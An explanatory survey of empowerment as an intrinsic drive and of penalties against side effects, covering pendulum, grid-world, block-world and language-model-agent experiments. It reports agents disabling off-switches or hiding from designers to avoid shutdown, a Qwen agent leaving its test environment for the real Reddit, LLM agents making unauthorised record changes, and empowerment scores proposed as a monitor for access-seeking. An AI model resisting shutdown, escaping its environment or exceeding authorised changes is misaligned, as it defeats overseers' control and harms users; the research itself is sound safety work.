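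The formula connects empowerment to the sensitivity of the dynamics, which physicists describe with Lyapunov exponents. These exponents measure how quickly two paths that start close together move apart. Tiomkin and his co-authors show that a generalised form of empowerment includes a version of these exponents restricted to the directions the agent can control. An agent that maximises empowerment in this setting moves to places where a small action makes a large difference. The authors do not expect this to make a system unstable when the agent's power is limited, but they leave the proof to later work.

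The method needs smooth dynamics because it relies on the effects of very small pushes. It suits a swinging pole better than a room full of boxes, where a push has no effect on a box until the robot touches it. The method also can't determine from very small pushes whether a larger one would knock over a vase.

### The variational lower bound

Mohamed and Rezende wanted a method that works directly from images and does not need the transition probabilities. They began by writing the mutual information the other way round, as the uncertainty about the action sequence that the final state removes:

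I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The first term is easy, since the agent chooses the distribution of its own actions. The second requires p(a | s′, s), the probability that the agent took sequence a, given that it started in s and ended in s′. The agent does not know this probability, so it trains a neural network, q(a | s′, s), to approximate it. For any q,

E[log p(a | s′, s)] − E[log q(a | s′, s)] ≥ 0

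where E[ ] stands for the average over the agent's actions and their outcomes. The left-hand side is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative and is zero only if they are identical. Since H(A | S′, s) = −E[log p(a | s′, s)], it follows that

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log q(a | s′, s)]

David Barber and Felix Agakov published this bound in 2004. The agent can estimate the right-hand side by trying action sequences and recording where they end.

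In the example with the box, suppose the robot pushes 40% of the time. The uncertainty about its action is 0.971 bits. If the box has moved, the robot must have pushed. If it has not, the probability that the robot pushed is 25%. A network that has learned this gives the exact value, 0.322 bits. A network that assigns 50% whenever the box has not moved gives 0.971 − 0.8 = 0.171 bits. A badly trained network therefore underestimates the empowerment of a state, and an agent may avoid a place only because its network has not yet learned how things work there.

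Training alternates between adjusting q to give a higher probability to the sequences the agent took and shifting the agent's choices towards sequences that q can recover from their results. Blahut–Arimoto alternates in the same way, but with the exact p in place of q. Mohamed and Rezende also trained another network to output the empowerment of a state directly, so that the agent does not have to repeat the procedure for every state. They capped the entropy of the actions because the bound can otherwise grow without limit when actions are continuous.

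In rooms of at most 400 states, empowerment estimated from images alone over a horizon of five steps was highest in the same places as the exact values, including the centre of a large room and the area near the doors between two rooms. In a world of two rooms, the correlation between estimated and exact values across cells was 1.00, although the absolute values were less accurate (R² = 0.90). In a world too large for the exact method, estimated empowerment was highest around a key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door that the key opened.

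Many later methods for discovering skills derive from this bound. In *Diversity Is All You Need*, by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues, the agent draws a random label z at the start of each episode and follows a policy that depends on it. A classifier q(z | s) predicts the label from the states the agent visits, and the reward is log q(z | s) − log p(z). The label replaces the action sequence in the bound. The agent learns behaviours that lead to recognisably different states, such as running forwards or backwards, and a designer can use them later for a task.

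Belikov points out that outcomes can be different without being useful. An agent in the middle of a circular field could assign a thin slice to each label and never go far from the centre. Adding up one-step rewards can also miss control that comes only from a combination of actions. Suppose a light comes on only when two successive actions differ. If the agent chooses each action at random, neither action alone gives any information about the light, but together they determine it.

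### Balancing without a reward

Pendulums are the standard test of whether empowerment produces useful behaviour. Jung and colleagues simulated a pole attached to a motor that was too weak to lift it in one movement. Balancing the pole upright required swinging it back and forth to gather energy, then stopping it at the top. The agent received no reward or target. It knew the equations of motion and chose greedily among five torques using three-step empowerment, which meant comparing 125 torque sequences. The agent swung the pole up directly and kept it balanced. Its movements were close to those of a controller optimised for this task with an explicit cost function.

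Empowerment is highest when the pole is balanced upright, because it can fall either way and a small torque can lead to very different future states. A pole hanging at the bottom tends to return to the same place whatever the motor does.

The researchers obtained similar results with two harder systems. A simulated bicycle stayed upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles. Once it had fallen, no action mattered, so its empowerment was zero. It fell from one starting position only because of errors in the empowerment estimate, and stayed up when the researchers used more samples. An acrobot, a gymnast-like figure with two links and a motor only at the hips, swung up into a handstand and held it, but the researchers had added a ready-made balancing controller to its list of actions. The controller worked only very close to the handstand, so the agent still had to discover when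 to use it.

In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin and his co-authors balanced a single and a double pendulum without such a ready-made action. They limited the torque on a one-metre, one-kilogram pole to 1 newton metre, about a tenth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The agent's horizon was only half a second, although the swing-up took about 13 seconds. It succeeded because empowerment changes smoothly across the states of a pendulum, and every swing took the pole a little closer to the top.

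These successes depend on the task, because they all require the agent to avoid states in which it can do nothing, which empowerment favours anyway. Jung and his co-authors note that an agent maximising empowerment would not hold the pole at a slant, even if its designer wanted it to. They also contrast smooth systems with those containing places such as a taxi's pick-up point or the area around a pushable box, which a greedy agent usually notices only within its horizon. Tiomkin and his co-authors doubt that greedy control would be enough for a system as complex as a humanoid robot, and suggest combining empowerment with problem-specific goals.

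### Exploration when rewards are sparse

If a task gives rewards in only a few states, an agent that explores at random can take a long time to find a reward. Jung and colleagues tested whether empowerment could direct the search. They reset the pendulum every 500 steps and withheld the equations of motion, so the agent had to learn them from experience using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. When a prediction was uncertain, the agent raised the empowerment value it assigned to the predicted state towards the theoretical maximum. This led it to try actions whose effects it was unsure of, and it returned to ordinary greedy control as its model improved.

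The researchers compared this empowerment agent with RMAX, an established learning algorithm that prefers unvisited states and then optimises an explicit cost. The cost was the same everywhere except in a tiny region around the balanced position. The empowerment agent reached that region after about 250 steps, within its first episode, and its behaviour was stable after three episodes. RMAX needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states. It performed somewhat better in the end, as expected, because it optimises the cost the researchers used to judge both agents.

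Empowerment accounts for only part of the difference in speed. RMAX had to learn the cost as well as the dynamics, and it treated each cell of its grid separately, whereas the Gaussian processes generalised from a few examples. The bonus for uncertainty was also separate from empowerment. The agent used empowerment to decide which part of the state space was worth learning about, and in this task that part contained the goal.

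### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

Agents built on language models work with text, which has too many possible states to list. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner developed a method for such agents, called EELMA, in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2026, first released in 2025). They recorded agents working on ordinary tasks and measured effective empowerment afterwards, to test whether it could serve as a general measure of ability that doesn't depend on a particular goal. They did not train the agents to maximise empowerment.

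EELMA estimates the mutual information between one action and the state at a random later time, given the present state, averaged over the states the agent visits. States in the near future count for more than distant ones. EELMA turns each text into a list of numbers and trains two scoring functions to pick out the true future from a set that includes futures from other recordings. One function receives the present text and the action, while the other receives only the present text. The average difference between their scores estimates how much the action helps to predict what comes next. This approximation can be negative, although true mutual information cannot.

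The researchers first tested EELMA on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with the directly calculated values. When the researchers varied the wording used to describe the same states, direct counting became unreliable because it counted each new phrase as a new state. In the grid world, the typical error was 0.30 bits for direct counting and 0.05 bits for EELMA.

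Agents with higher effective empowerment also tended to do better at their tasks. When an agent was not told to reason step by step, its empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and its performance fell too. The researchers then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of the four kinds of site, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94. In a customer-service test with airline tasks, larger versions of the model Qwen2.5 had both higher empowerment and higher reward.

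Empowerment did not always track reward. On a simulated shopping site, the two were unrelated, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. On a copy of Reddit, a Qwen model scored high on empowerment but did badly at its tasks. In 40% of its attempts, it left the test environment for outside websites, including the real Reddit, where it could reach many states unrelated to its task. In customer-service tasks for a shop, smaller models scored higher on empowerment because they invented invalid commands that produced varied error messages. Across all of WebArena, the correlation between empowerment and reward was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the number of different states visited, did worse.

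Song and colleagues also scored individual actions. In the two games, moves that changed the position scored higher than illegal moves. In another experiment, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and use them to log in as a shop administrator. A GPT-4o agent that could remember one previous step succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid log-in details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which give no access by themselves. The researchers suggest that these scores could help people monitor agents for attempts to gain more access than they should have. Such a monitor would flag important moments without anyone listing them in advance, but a person or another test would have to decide whether a flagged action was harmful.

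### Other intrinsic drives

Researchers have proposed several other drives that need no task, and some resemble empowerment, but the differences are easier to see in terms of entropy. For a single action, mutual information is H(S′ | s) minus H(S′ | A, s), the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. A curious agent rewarded for prediction errors seeks this uncertainty, whereas an agent that maximises empowerment avoids it. An agent that seeks novelty maximises H(S), the variety of all the states it visits. Belikov notes that an agent can have a high H(S′ | s) while staying in one small area, if it can switch between many states there. A drive for novelty would lead it to explore the rest of the world.

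Causal entropic forces, which Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed in 2013, push an agent towards states from which the future could unfold in many ways. Their definition uses the entropy of whole future paths, including variety that comes from chance. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin and his co-authors derive a "kicked" version that counts only the variety due to the agent's first action. This version is a special case of their generalised empowerment, and it also balanced the pendulum, after about 10 seconds. Causal entropic forces and empowerment lead to similar behaviour where little happens by chance, but can diverge where much does.

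*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) compares empowerment with two other proposals. One is the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to take as varied a path as possible through actions and states. The agent avoids death because a dead agent has no more paths to take. It has to actually follow varied paths, whereas an agent can have high potential empowerment without doing so. Depending on how the designer weights the terms of the objective, random events can also raise the agent's score.

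The other proposal is active inference, in which an agent acts to minimise the surprise it expects. The agent has a built-in distribution of preferred observations, such as a normal body temperature, and chooses actions that should lead to them. It also values actions that will tell it more about the hidden state of the world. Kiefer argues that active inference and empowerment are closely related, although they seem opposed because empowerment favours a wide variety of possible observations. He cites an earlier claim that empowerment is what remains of active inference when all courses of action are equally risky, where risk is the difference between the observations an agent expects and those it prefers.

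The drives differ in how they treat a lamp that flickers at random and a lamp with a reliable switch:

| Drive | Lamp that flickers at random | Lamp with a reliable switch |
|---|---|---|
| Potential empowerment | No value | Valuable to be near, used or not |
| Effective empowerment | No reward | Reward for varied use |
| Curiosity (prediction error) | Lasting reward | Reward until the agent can predict it |
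| Curiosity (learning progress) | Little or no reward | Reward while the agent is learning |
| Causal entropic forces | Counts as future variety | Counts as future variety |
| Surprise minimisation | Unwelcome, unless the agent prefers flickering | Reason to choose the preferred setting |

The term that Kiefer calls risk could greatly change how the household robot behaves. If the robot's preferred observations included the vase on its shelf and the jigsaw on the table, it would have a reason to leave both alone, which empowerment alone does not give it. But a designer would have to specify those preferences, and the robot might also put the jigsaw back after its owner had cleared it away.

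## What it means to disrupt an environment

A robot with preferred observations would leave the vase and the jigsaw alone only if its designer had listed them. Nobody can list everything in a house that a robot should not change, so researchers have looked for a general measure of disruption. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) begins with two examples. In one, an agent has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. By default, both agents will break something they cannot repair. Breaking the vase is a side effect, because the first agent could go around it and lose only a little time. The second agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so breaking them is part of its task.

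A strict ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette, however much the designer wanted it. Krakovna and her co-authors therefore subtract a penalty from the reward. At each step, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward and sₜ₊₁ is the state after the agent's action. The baseline, s′ₜ₊₁, is the state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference between the two states, and β scales the penalty for that difference.

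Suppose the detour reduces the reward by 1, the omelette is worth 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs gives a deviation of 0.5. With β = 10, the penalty for each breakage is 5, so the agent walks around the vase and still makes the omelette. With β = 1 it would walk into the vase, and with β = 200 it would not make the omelette. The formula penalises change without identifying which changes a task needs, so the agent makes a change when the reward is higher than the penalty.

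### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the environment's starting state. This works well if only the agent causes change. Otherwise, the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a clock, whose hands move whatever the agent does.

An agent can lower such a penalty by preventing changes, which Krakovna and her co-authors call interference. In their example, a dish on a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt is moving towards a hungry person who will eat it. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent whose baseline is the starting state has a reason to take it off the belt.

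*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a formal test. The designer sets the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty or bonus remains, such as the paper's bonus for staying able to do later tasks. The designer also chooses a default policy, such as doing nothing. If another policy scores higher than the default, the agent has an interference incentive. The test suits the household robot, which already has no task reward.

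The inaction baseline removes this incentive in the restaurant. It is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty when they eat it.

But the inaction baseline can create a different bad incentive, called offsetting. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent continues to be penalised for it after the rescue. The agent can avoid further penalties by collecting the reward, then putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

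Turner and his co-authors introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalised for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and has no reason to undo it afterwards.

But comparing only the next state misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline, and compares the two futures.

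Krakovna's 2020 paper shows that rollouts are not always enough. In its example, an agent leaves a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout penalises the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty, because the broken vase is the default outcome once the door is open. The paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline from the start of the episode, which gives the agent a reason to close the door but also brings back offsetting.

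Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find both baselines unsatisfactory because neither distinguishes between undoing the means to a task and undoing its purpose. Closing the door undoes something the agent did only as a means to its task, while returning the vase to the belt undoes the purpose of the task. One proposed remedy is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays complete, but they object that this would give the agent a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

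*Low impact agency* (2023) argues that reversing an old change can do serious harm, because other people may have made decisions based on it. If the household robot moved the boxes months ago and the owner has since put a desk where they used to be, moving them back would be a new disruption.

### Measuring the deviation

Several deviation measures use reachability, which is how easily an agent can get from a state x to a state y:

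R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ], over all policies

N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent can never reach y, R is zero. With γᵣ = 1, R is the highest probability of reaching y under any policy, however long it takes.

The unreachability measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

d = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

If the robot has moved a box and needs ten steps to restore the baseline, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a deviation of 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10. Without discounting, the deviation is zero. If the robot has broken a vase, the deviation is 1 with or without discounting. It is also 1 if the robot has broken a hundred vases, so after one irreversible action, further damage adds no penalty.

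Relative reachability, which Krakovna and her co-authors proposed instead, is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

|S| is the number of states. With two vases there are four states, since each vase is either whole or broken. An agent that has broken nothing can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach only two, so without discounting it has lost half of the states and the deviation is 1/2. After breaking both it can reach only one, and the deviation is 3/4.

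The measure depends on which states the agent can reach as well as on how many. Suppose the second vase would have broken by default, and the agent saves it but breaks the first. The agent can then reach two states, as many as in the baseline, but it can no longer reach one of the baseline's two, so the deviation is 1/4.

The penalty does not grow in proportion to the damage, though. After k broken vases the deviation is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so the tenth vase adds less than a thousandth. The penalty also weights all states equally, although people care about some more than others. Krakovna and her co-authors suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback.

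Attainable utility replaces states with reward functions. For a set of m reward functions, the deviation is

d = (1/m) Σ |Vᵢ(s′ₜ) − Vᵢ(sₜ)|

where Vᵢ is the most reward the agent could still collect under reward function i. Turner and his co-authors started from the problem of a designer who specifies the wrong reward and corrects it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment it would need. Nobody knows the correct reward function in advance, but an action that damages the prospects of many arbitrary goals will probably damage the prospects of the correct one as well.

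Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent the reward

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent can expect under auxiliary reward function i if it takes action a now, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. λ has the same role as β.

Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility also counts gains, so it penalises an agent for becoming more capable. Turner and his co-authors justify this with an agent that expects its designer to switch it off if it does nothing. It could not pursue any goal once off, so hiding from the designer raises its attainable utility compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would be zero for hiding, whereas a penalty on all changes would be large. The drawback is that the penalty also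 applies to improvements that people would welcome.

### The sushi, vase and box experiments

Krakovna and her co-authors tested the combinations of baseline and deviation measure in small grid worlds. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. It trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. They scored the desired behaviour 1 and the undesired behaviour 0, hid this score from the agent, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

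The result for each penalty in each world is the one with the best hidden score among eight values of the penalty weight β, from 0.1 to 300. The successes are therefore best cases, since the designer of a new robot has no hidden score to use in choosing β. The failures are more informative, because none of the eight values prevented them.

In the sushi world, the agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt made the journey neither longer nor shorter. In the vase world, it earned 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. In the box world, a box blocked the way to the goal. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where the agent could never get it out. A slightly longer route pushed it to the right, where the agent could still move it. The table lists the worlds in which the agent misbehaved:

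| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box; vase if discounted | Box |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Sushi | Vase if discounted | None |
| Relative reachability, all changes | Sushi | Vase | None |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Sushi | Vase in some runs | None |
| Attainable utility, all changes | Sushi | Vase | None |

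With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility made the agent take the sushi away from the person, which scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so these penalties caused more disruption than they prevented. Unreachability avoided the problem only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices.

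In the vase world, most of the penalties with the inaction baseline led the agent to rescue the vase and then put it back. Undiscounted measures that counted only losses did not, because the agent could always return the vase to the belt. The rescue therefore made no state unreachable, and the agent had no penalty to offset by putting the vase back.

Unreachability failed in the box world with every baseline. Pushing the box into the corner is irreversible, but strictly speaking so is pushing it to the right, because the agent can push it back but then ends up on the other side of it. Both routes therefore received the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one. Relative reachability and attainable utility gave a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, which puts many more states out of reach.

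### The off-switch and larger tests

In a fourth world, an off-switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, because doing nothing would have ended the episode and staying on lost them nothing by comparison. Agents penalised for all changes left it alone. With the starting-state baseline, no agent disabled the switch. Krakovna and her co-authors think this was probably because disabling it is irreversible.

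*Conservative Agency* reports a similar test in which the agent with the starting-state baseline did disable the switch unless λ was above 1. Turner's team used a fixed λ of 0.67, whereas Krakovna's team chose the best weight for each world, which may explain the difference. Turner's team also found that a one-step comparison is too weak. An agent that waits for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting looks almost as good as disabling it now. In their worked example, this comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being switched off would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor they used. With rollouts, the agent let the episode end.

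Turner and colleagues' full method, with the stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty on all changes, produced the desired behaviour in all five of their worlds, which tested for trapping a box, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, offsetting, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the tests for offsetting and the off-switch. They expected it to pass all five if it used the same baseline as their method and also counted gains, so the results do not show that attainable utility is the better measure. The practical advantage of attainable utility is that it needs less computation. Relative reachability requires an estimate for every pair of states, whereas attainable utility prevented side effects in the box world with five random reward functions.

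*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. It measured side effects by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have evolved without the agent. A single auxiliary reward function, which the agent learned from random exploration, was enough to reduce side effects. In the task with randomly appearing cells, the agent earned 111% of the reward of an ordinary agent and caused 39% of its side effects. In another task, it avoided only a quarter of the ordinary agent's side effects.

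A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state prevented more side effects than attainable utility did in two of the three static tasks, but the agent earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent using this penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. Measuring change from the starting state is therefore adequate only when the environment doesn't change on its own, as the sushi restaurant example also shows.

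### Known difficulties

All versions of the inaction baseline depend on an action that counts as doing nothing. A robot in a living room can stand still, but an agent driving a car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and her co-authors point out that this agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but it is specific to driving, and these methods were meant to avoid rules for each task.

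Rollouts have a related weakness. If an agent is considering a jump, the rollout simulates it doing nothing after take-off, so the simulated agent cannot prepare to land. Lindner and his co-authors suggest simulating what the agent would do under its own policy instead.

They also describe worlds so sensitive that every action changes a great deal. A robot that crosses a room may alter the weather weeks later. A strong penalty for changing the world would stop the robot from moving, and a weak one might permit real damage. This problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting distant consequences.

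A large change is also not necessarily harmful. In another of their examples, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty would not help, because the penalty measures the wrong thing.

The weight is hard to set even when the measure is sound. A designer can start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful, but a single reduction might take the agent from doing nothing to behaving unsafely. In SafeLife, raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the side-effect score from 2.19 to 0.99 and the reward from 30.9 to 12.1. At a weight of 5, the agent stopped moving.

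In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) modelled the problem these penalties solve as one in which the agent learns its true objective only after a delay. Until then, it should balance its expected reward against its ability to pursue many possible objectives. They gave agents a new, random objective after ten steps in a grid world, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent trained with attainable utility preservation outscored an ordinary agent for 78% of the objectives in the box world, but for only 49% in a world with a pacing person. The model does not specify how to build the penalty, and choosing a baseline and whether to count gains "remains more of an art than a science".

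### The state of the field in 2025 and 2026

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes one of these penalties among five ranked objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The objectives are weighted so that the task reward cannot outweigh the others. The low-impact objective is a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that cannot see the whole state. In the one-round version of the model, doing nothing represents an unchanged world, not an action the agent could take. This avoids the crash in the car example, but comparing outcomes with an unchanged world could again lead the agent to interfere when other things in the environment change.

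Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address the choice of weight. They replace the auxiliary reward functions with any set of scores qᵢ, such as ratings from smaller AI models, and the action of doing nothing with a cautious baseline action a₀. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λₜ Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is its own estimate of the action's usefulness. After each step the weight changes according to

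λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the observed harm, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a harmful step with ℓₜ = 1 raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore holds steady on average when one step in ten is harmful.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm up to step t is at most α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1), where λ̄ is the weight above which the agent always takes the baseline action and λ₀ is the starting weight. The second term shrinks towards zero as t grows. The proof holds for any sequence of situations, but it assumes that the baseline action is harmless.

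They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical acts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options. In one game, a target of 10% cut the violation rate from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the player kept 76% of its reward. In another, the rate fell from 21.5% to 10.9%.

Overman and Bayati compared the calibrated agent with one that used a fixed weight, in a grid world with seasons. Animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and the agent did harm by entering their cells. In sample runs of 70 steps, the calibrated agent did less harm in summer than the fixed-weight agent (61 against 88). In winter it visited more cells (36 against 19) but did more harm (55 against 19). Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off. However, the rule controlled how often the agent harmed any animals, not how many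 it harmed. They add that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It also needs someone to report harm after each step or soon afterwards, whereas the original penalties were meant to work without anyone defining harm.

Researchers have mostly studied the side effects of agents built on language models by evaluating finished systems, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). One such evaluation, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), tests eleven models of the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. It defines collateral damage as any change to the records that the user did not authorise. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer might also comment on a linked internal ticket.

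The models caused such damage in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Ambiguous requests were the main cause. For example, when two emails fitted the description, the models often picked one, although they were instructed to ask. On requests with a clear meaning, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. The benchmark checks changes against a list of permitted ones instead of a baseline, so it does not need to simulate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But someone has to write that list for every task, and the score does not reflect how much harm a change does.

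### Three senses of "avoiding disruption"

These methods address three different aims. An agent can avoid irreversible losses, it can change as little as possible, or it can refrain from interfering with what other people and natural processes are doing. The household robot could satisfy some of these and violate others:

| What the robot does | Irreversible loss | Change from how the room was | Interference |
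|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moves the boxes to another wall | No | Yes | No |
| Stops the owner from putting the jigsaw away | No | No | Yes |
| Catches the vase when the cat knocks it over | No | No | Yes |

An undiscounted penalty on losses applies only to the first row. Moving the boxes would incur no penalty even if gains counted as well, because the robot can move them back and still reach all the same states. To penalise the move, a designer has to use discounting, so that the steps needed to put the boxes back count. An inaction baseline removes the robot's reason to keep the jigsaw on the table, but if the penalty covers all changes, it also applies to catching the vase, which most owners would welcome.

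Each aim also leaves open whose losses count. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Relative reachability has the same limitation, since it depends on which states the agent can reach. If the robot puts the jigsaw on a shelf too high for the owner to reach but can take it down again, it has made no state permanently unreachable for itself.

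## What empowerment-maximising agents do to their surroundings in experiments

In a 2014 study, Salge and colleagues tested whether an agent with no task reshapes its surroundings. Their simulated agents could dig up, move and destroy parts of their world, and had no objective except empowerment. Later experiments added tools, neighbours and opponents.

### The block world

The researchers modelled their world on the computer game Minecraft, as a three-dimensional grid in which each location holds a block of earth, the agent or nothing. A block stays in place even with nothing beneath it, but an agent without support falls. On each turn the agent chooses one of twelve actions. It can move in one of four directions, interact with one of the six neighbouring locations, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. The agent can carry only one block at a time, so interacting means picking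 up a block or, if it already has one, putting it down in an empty location.

The agent chooses each action greedily. For each of the twelve possible actions, it uses a perfect model of the world to work out the resulting state. From that state it simulates 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counts how many different locations it ends up in. It then takes the action with the highest count, breaking ties at random. Sampling is necessary because there are about 15,000 trillion possible sequences of 15 actions.

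Empowerment in this study measures the agent's mobility, because two outcomes count as different only if the agent ends up in different locations. The arrangement of the blocks matters only if it changes where the agent can go, so a wall and a heap of rubble score the same if the agent can reach the same places around them.

### Three bodies, three worlds

The first experiment used a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five layers. The agent started in the middle of the surface. Salge and his co-authors gave it one of three bodies and looked at the world after 1,000 turns:

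| Body | How it moves | Typical world after 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Non-climbing | Walks on the level and falls | Almost unchanged |
| Flying | Moves in all six directions and does not fall | Blocks destroyed through the middle, often with corners left standing |
| Climbing | Walks, falls and can step up one block | A stepped pit, with staircases to the upper layers |

The non-climbing agent usually left the earth alone because digging would have trapped it. By an exact count, it could reach 54 locations from the surface, nine at ground level and 45 underground. If it removed the block under its feet, it would fall one layer and could never get back up, so it could reach only the 45 underground locations.

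Earth was only an obstacle to the flying agent, which dug down through the middle and destroyed the blocks it removed. Digging was slow because each layer required it to pick up a block, move down and then destroy the block. Once the shaft was open, it could descend a layer in a single turn. It often left the corners standing because the small gain from clearing them did not justify leaving the middle.

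The climbing agent's behaviour varied most from run to run. It usually dug a pit first, then used the blocks to build steps up to layers it could not otherwise reach. The pit also served as a staircase, so the agent could move quickly between the bottom of the world and the top. In a typical run, its empowerment rose until about turn 700, after which the agent stayed at the top of its stairs.

How an agent changes its surroundings depends on the starting world as well as its body. In *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013), a shorter forerunner of the study, an agent surrounded by solid earth dug tunnels and destroyed the blocks it removed. In a world with earth only in the lower half, it moved blocks to build structures like stairs.

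All three bodies had the same objective and method of choosing actions, so empowerment alone does not determine whether an agent preserves or reshapes its surroundings. The one agent that left its world intact did so because changing it would have reduced the agent's mobility. If it had been able to climb out of a hole, the same objective would have led it to dig.

### Living in a world made for another body

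Salge and his co-authors also measured how well each world suited agents with other bodies. Each turn, they replaced the agent with one of a different kind in the same position and estimated the replacement's empowerment. The climbing agent's finished world gave less empowerment to the flying and non-climbing agents than to the climber. The flying agent's world suited the other two badly. While the climber was building, the estimates for the other bodies fluctuated widely. Its world happened to suit a flying agent too between turns 500 and 600, but later changes removed that benefit.

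The flyer and the climber each built a world that gave its builder more empowerment than it gave the other, so the differences were not simply due to one body being better than another. The non-climbing agent had little empowerment almost everywhere. Even in the world it had kept flat, the other two bodies had more empowerment than it did.

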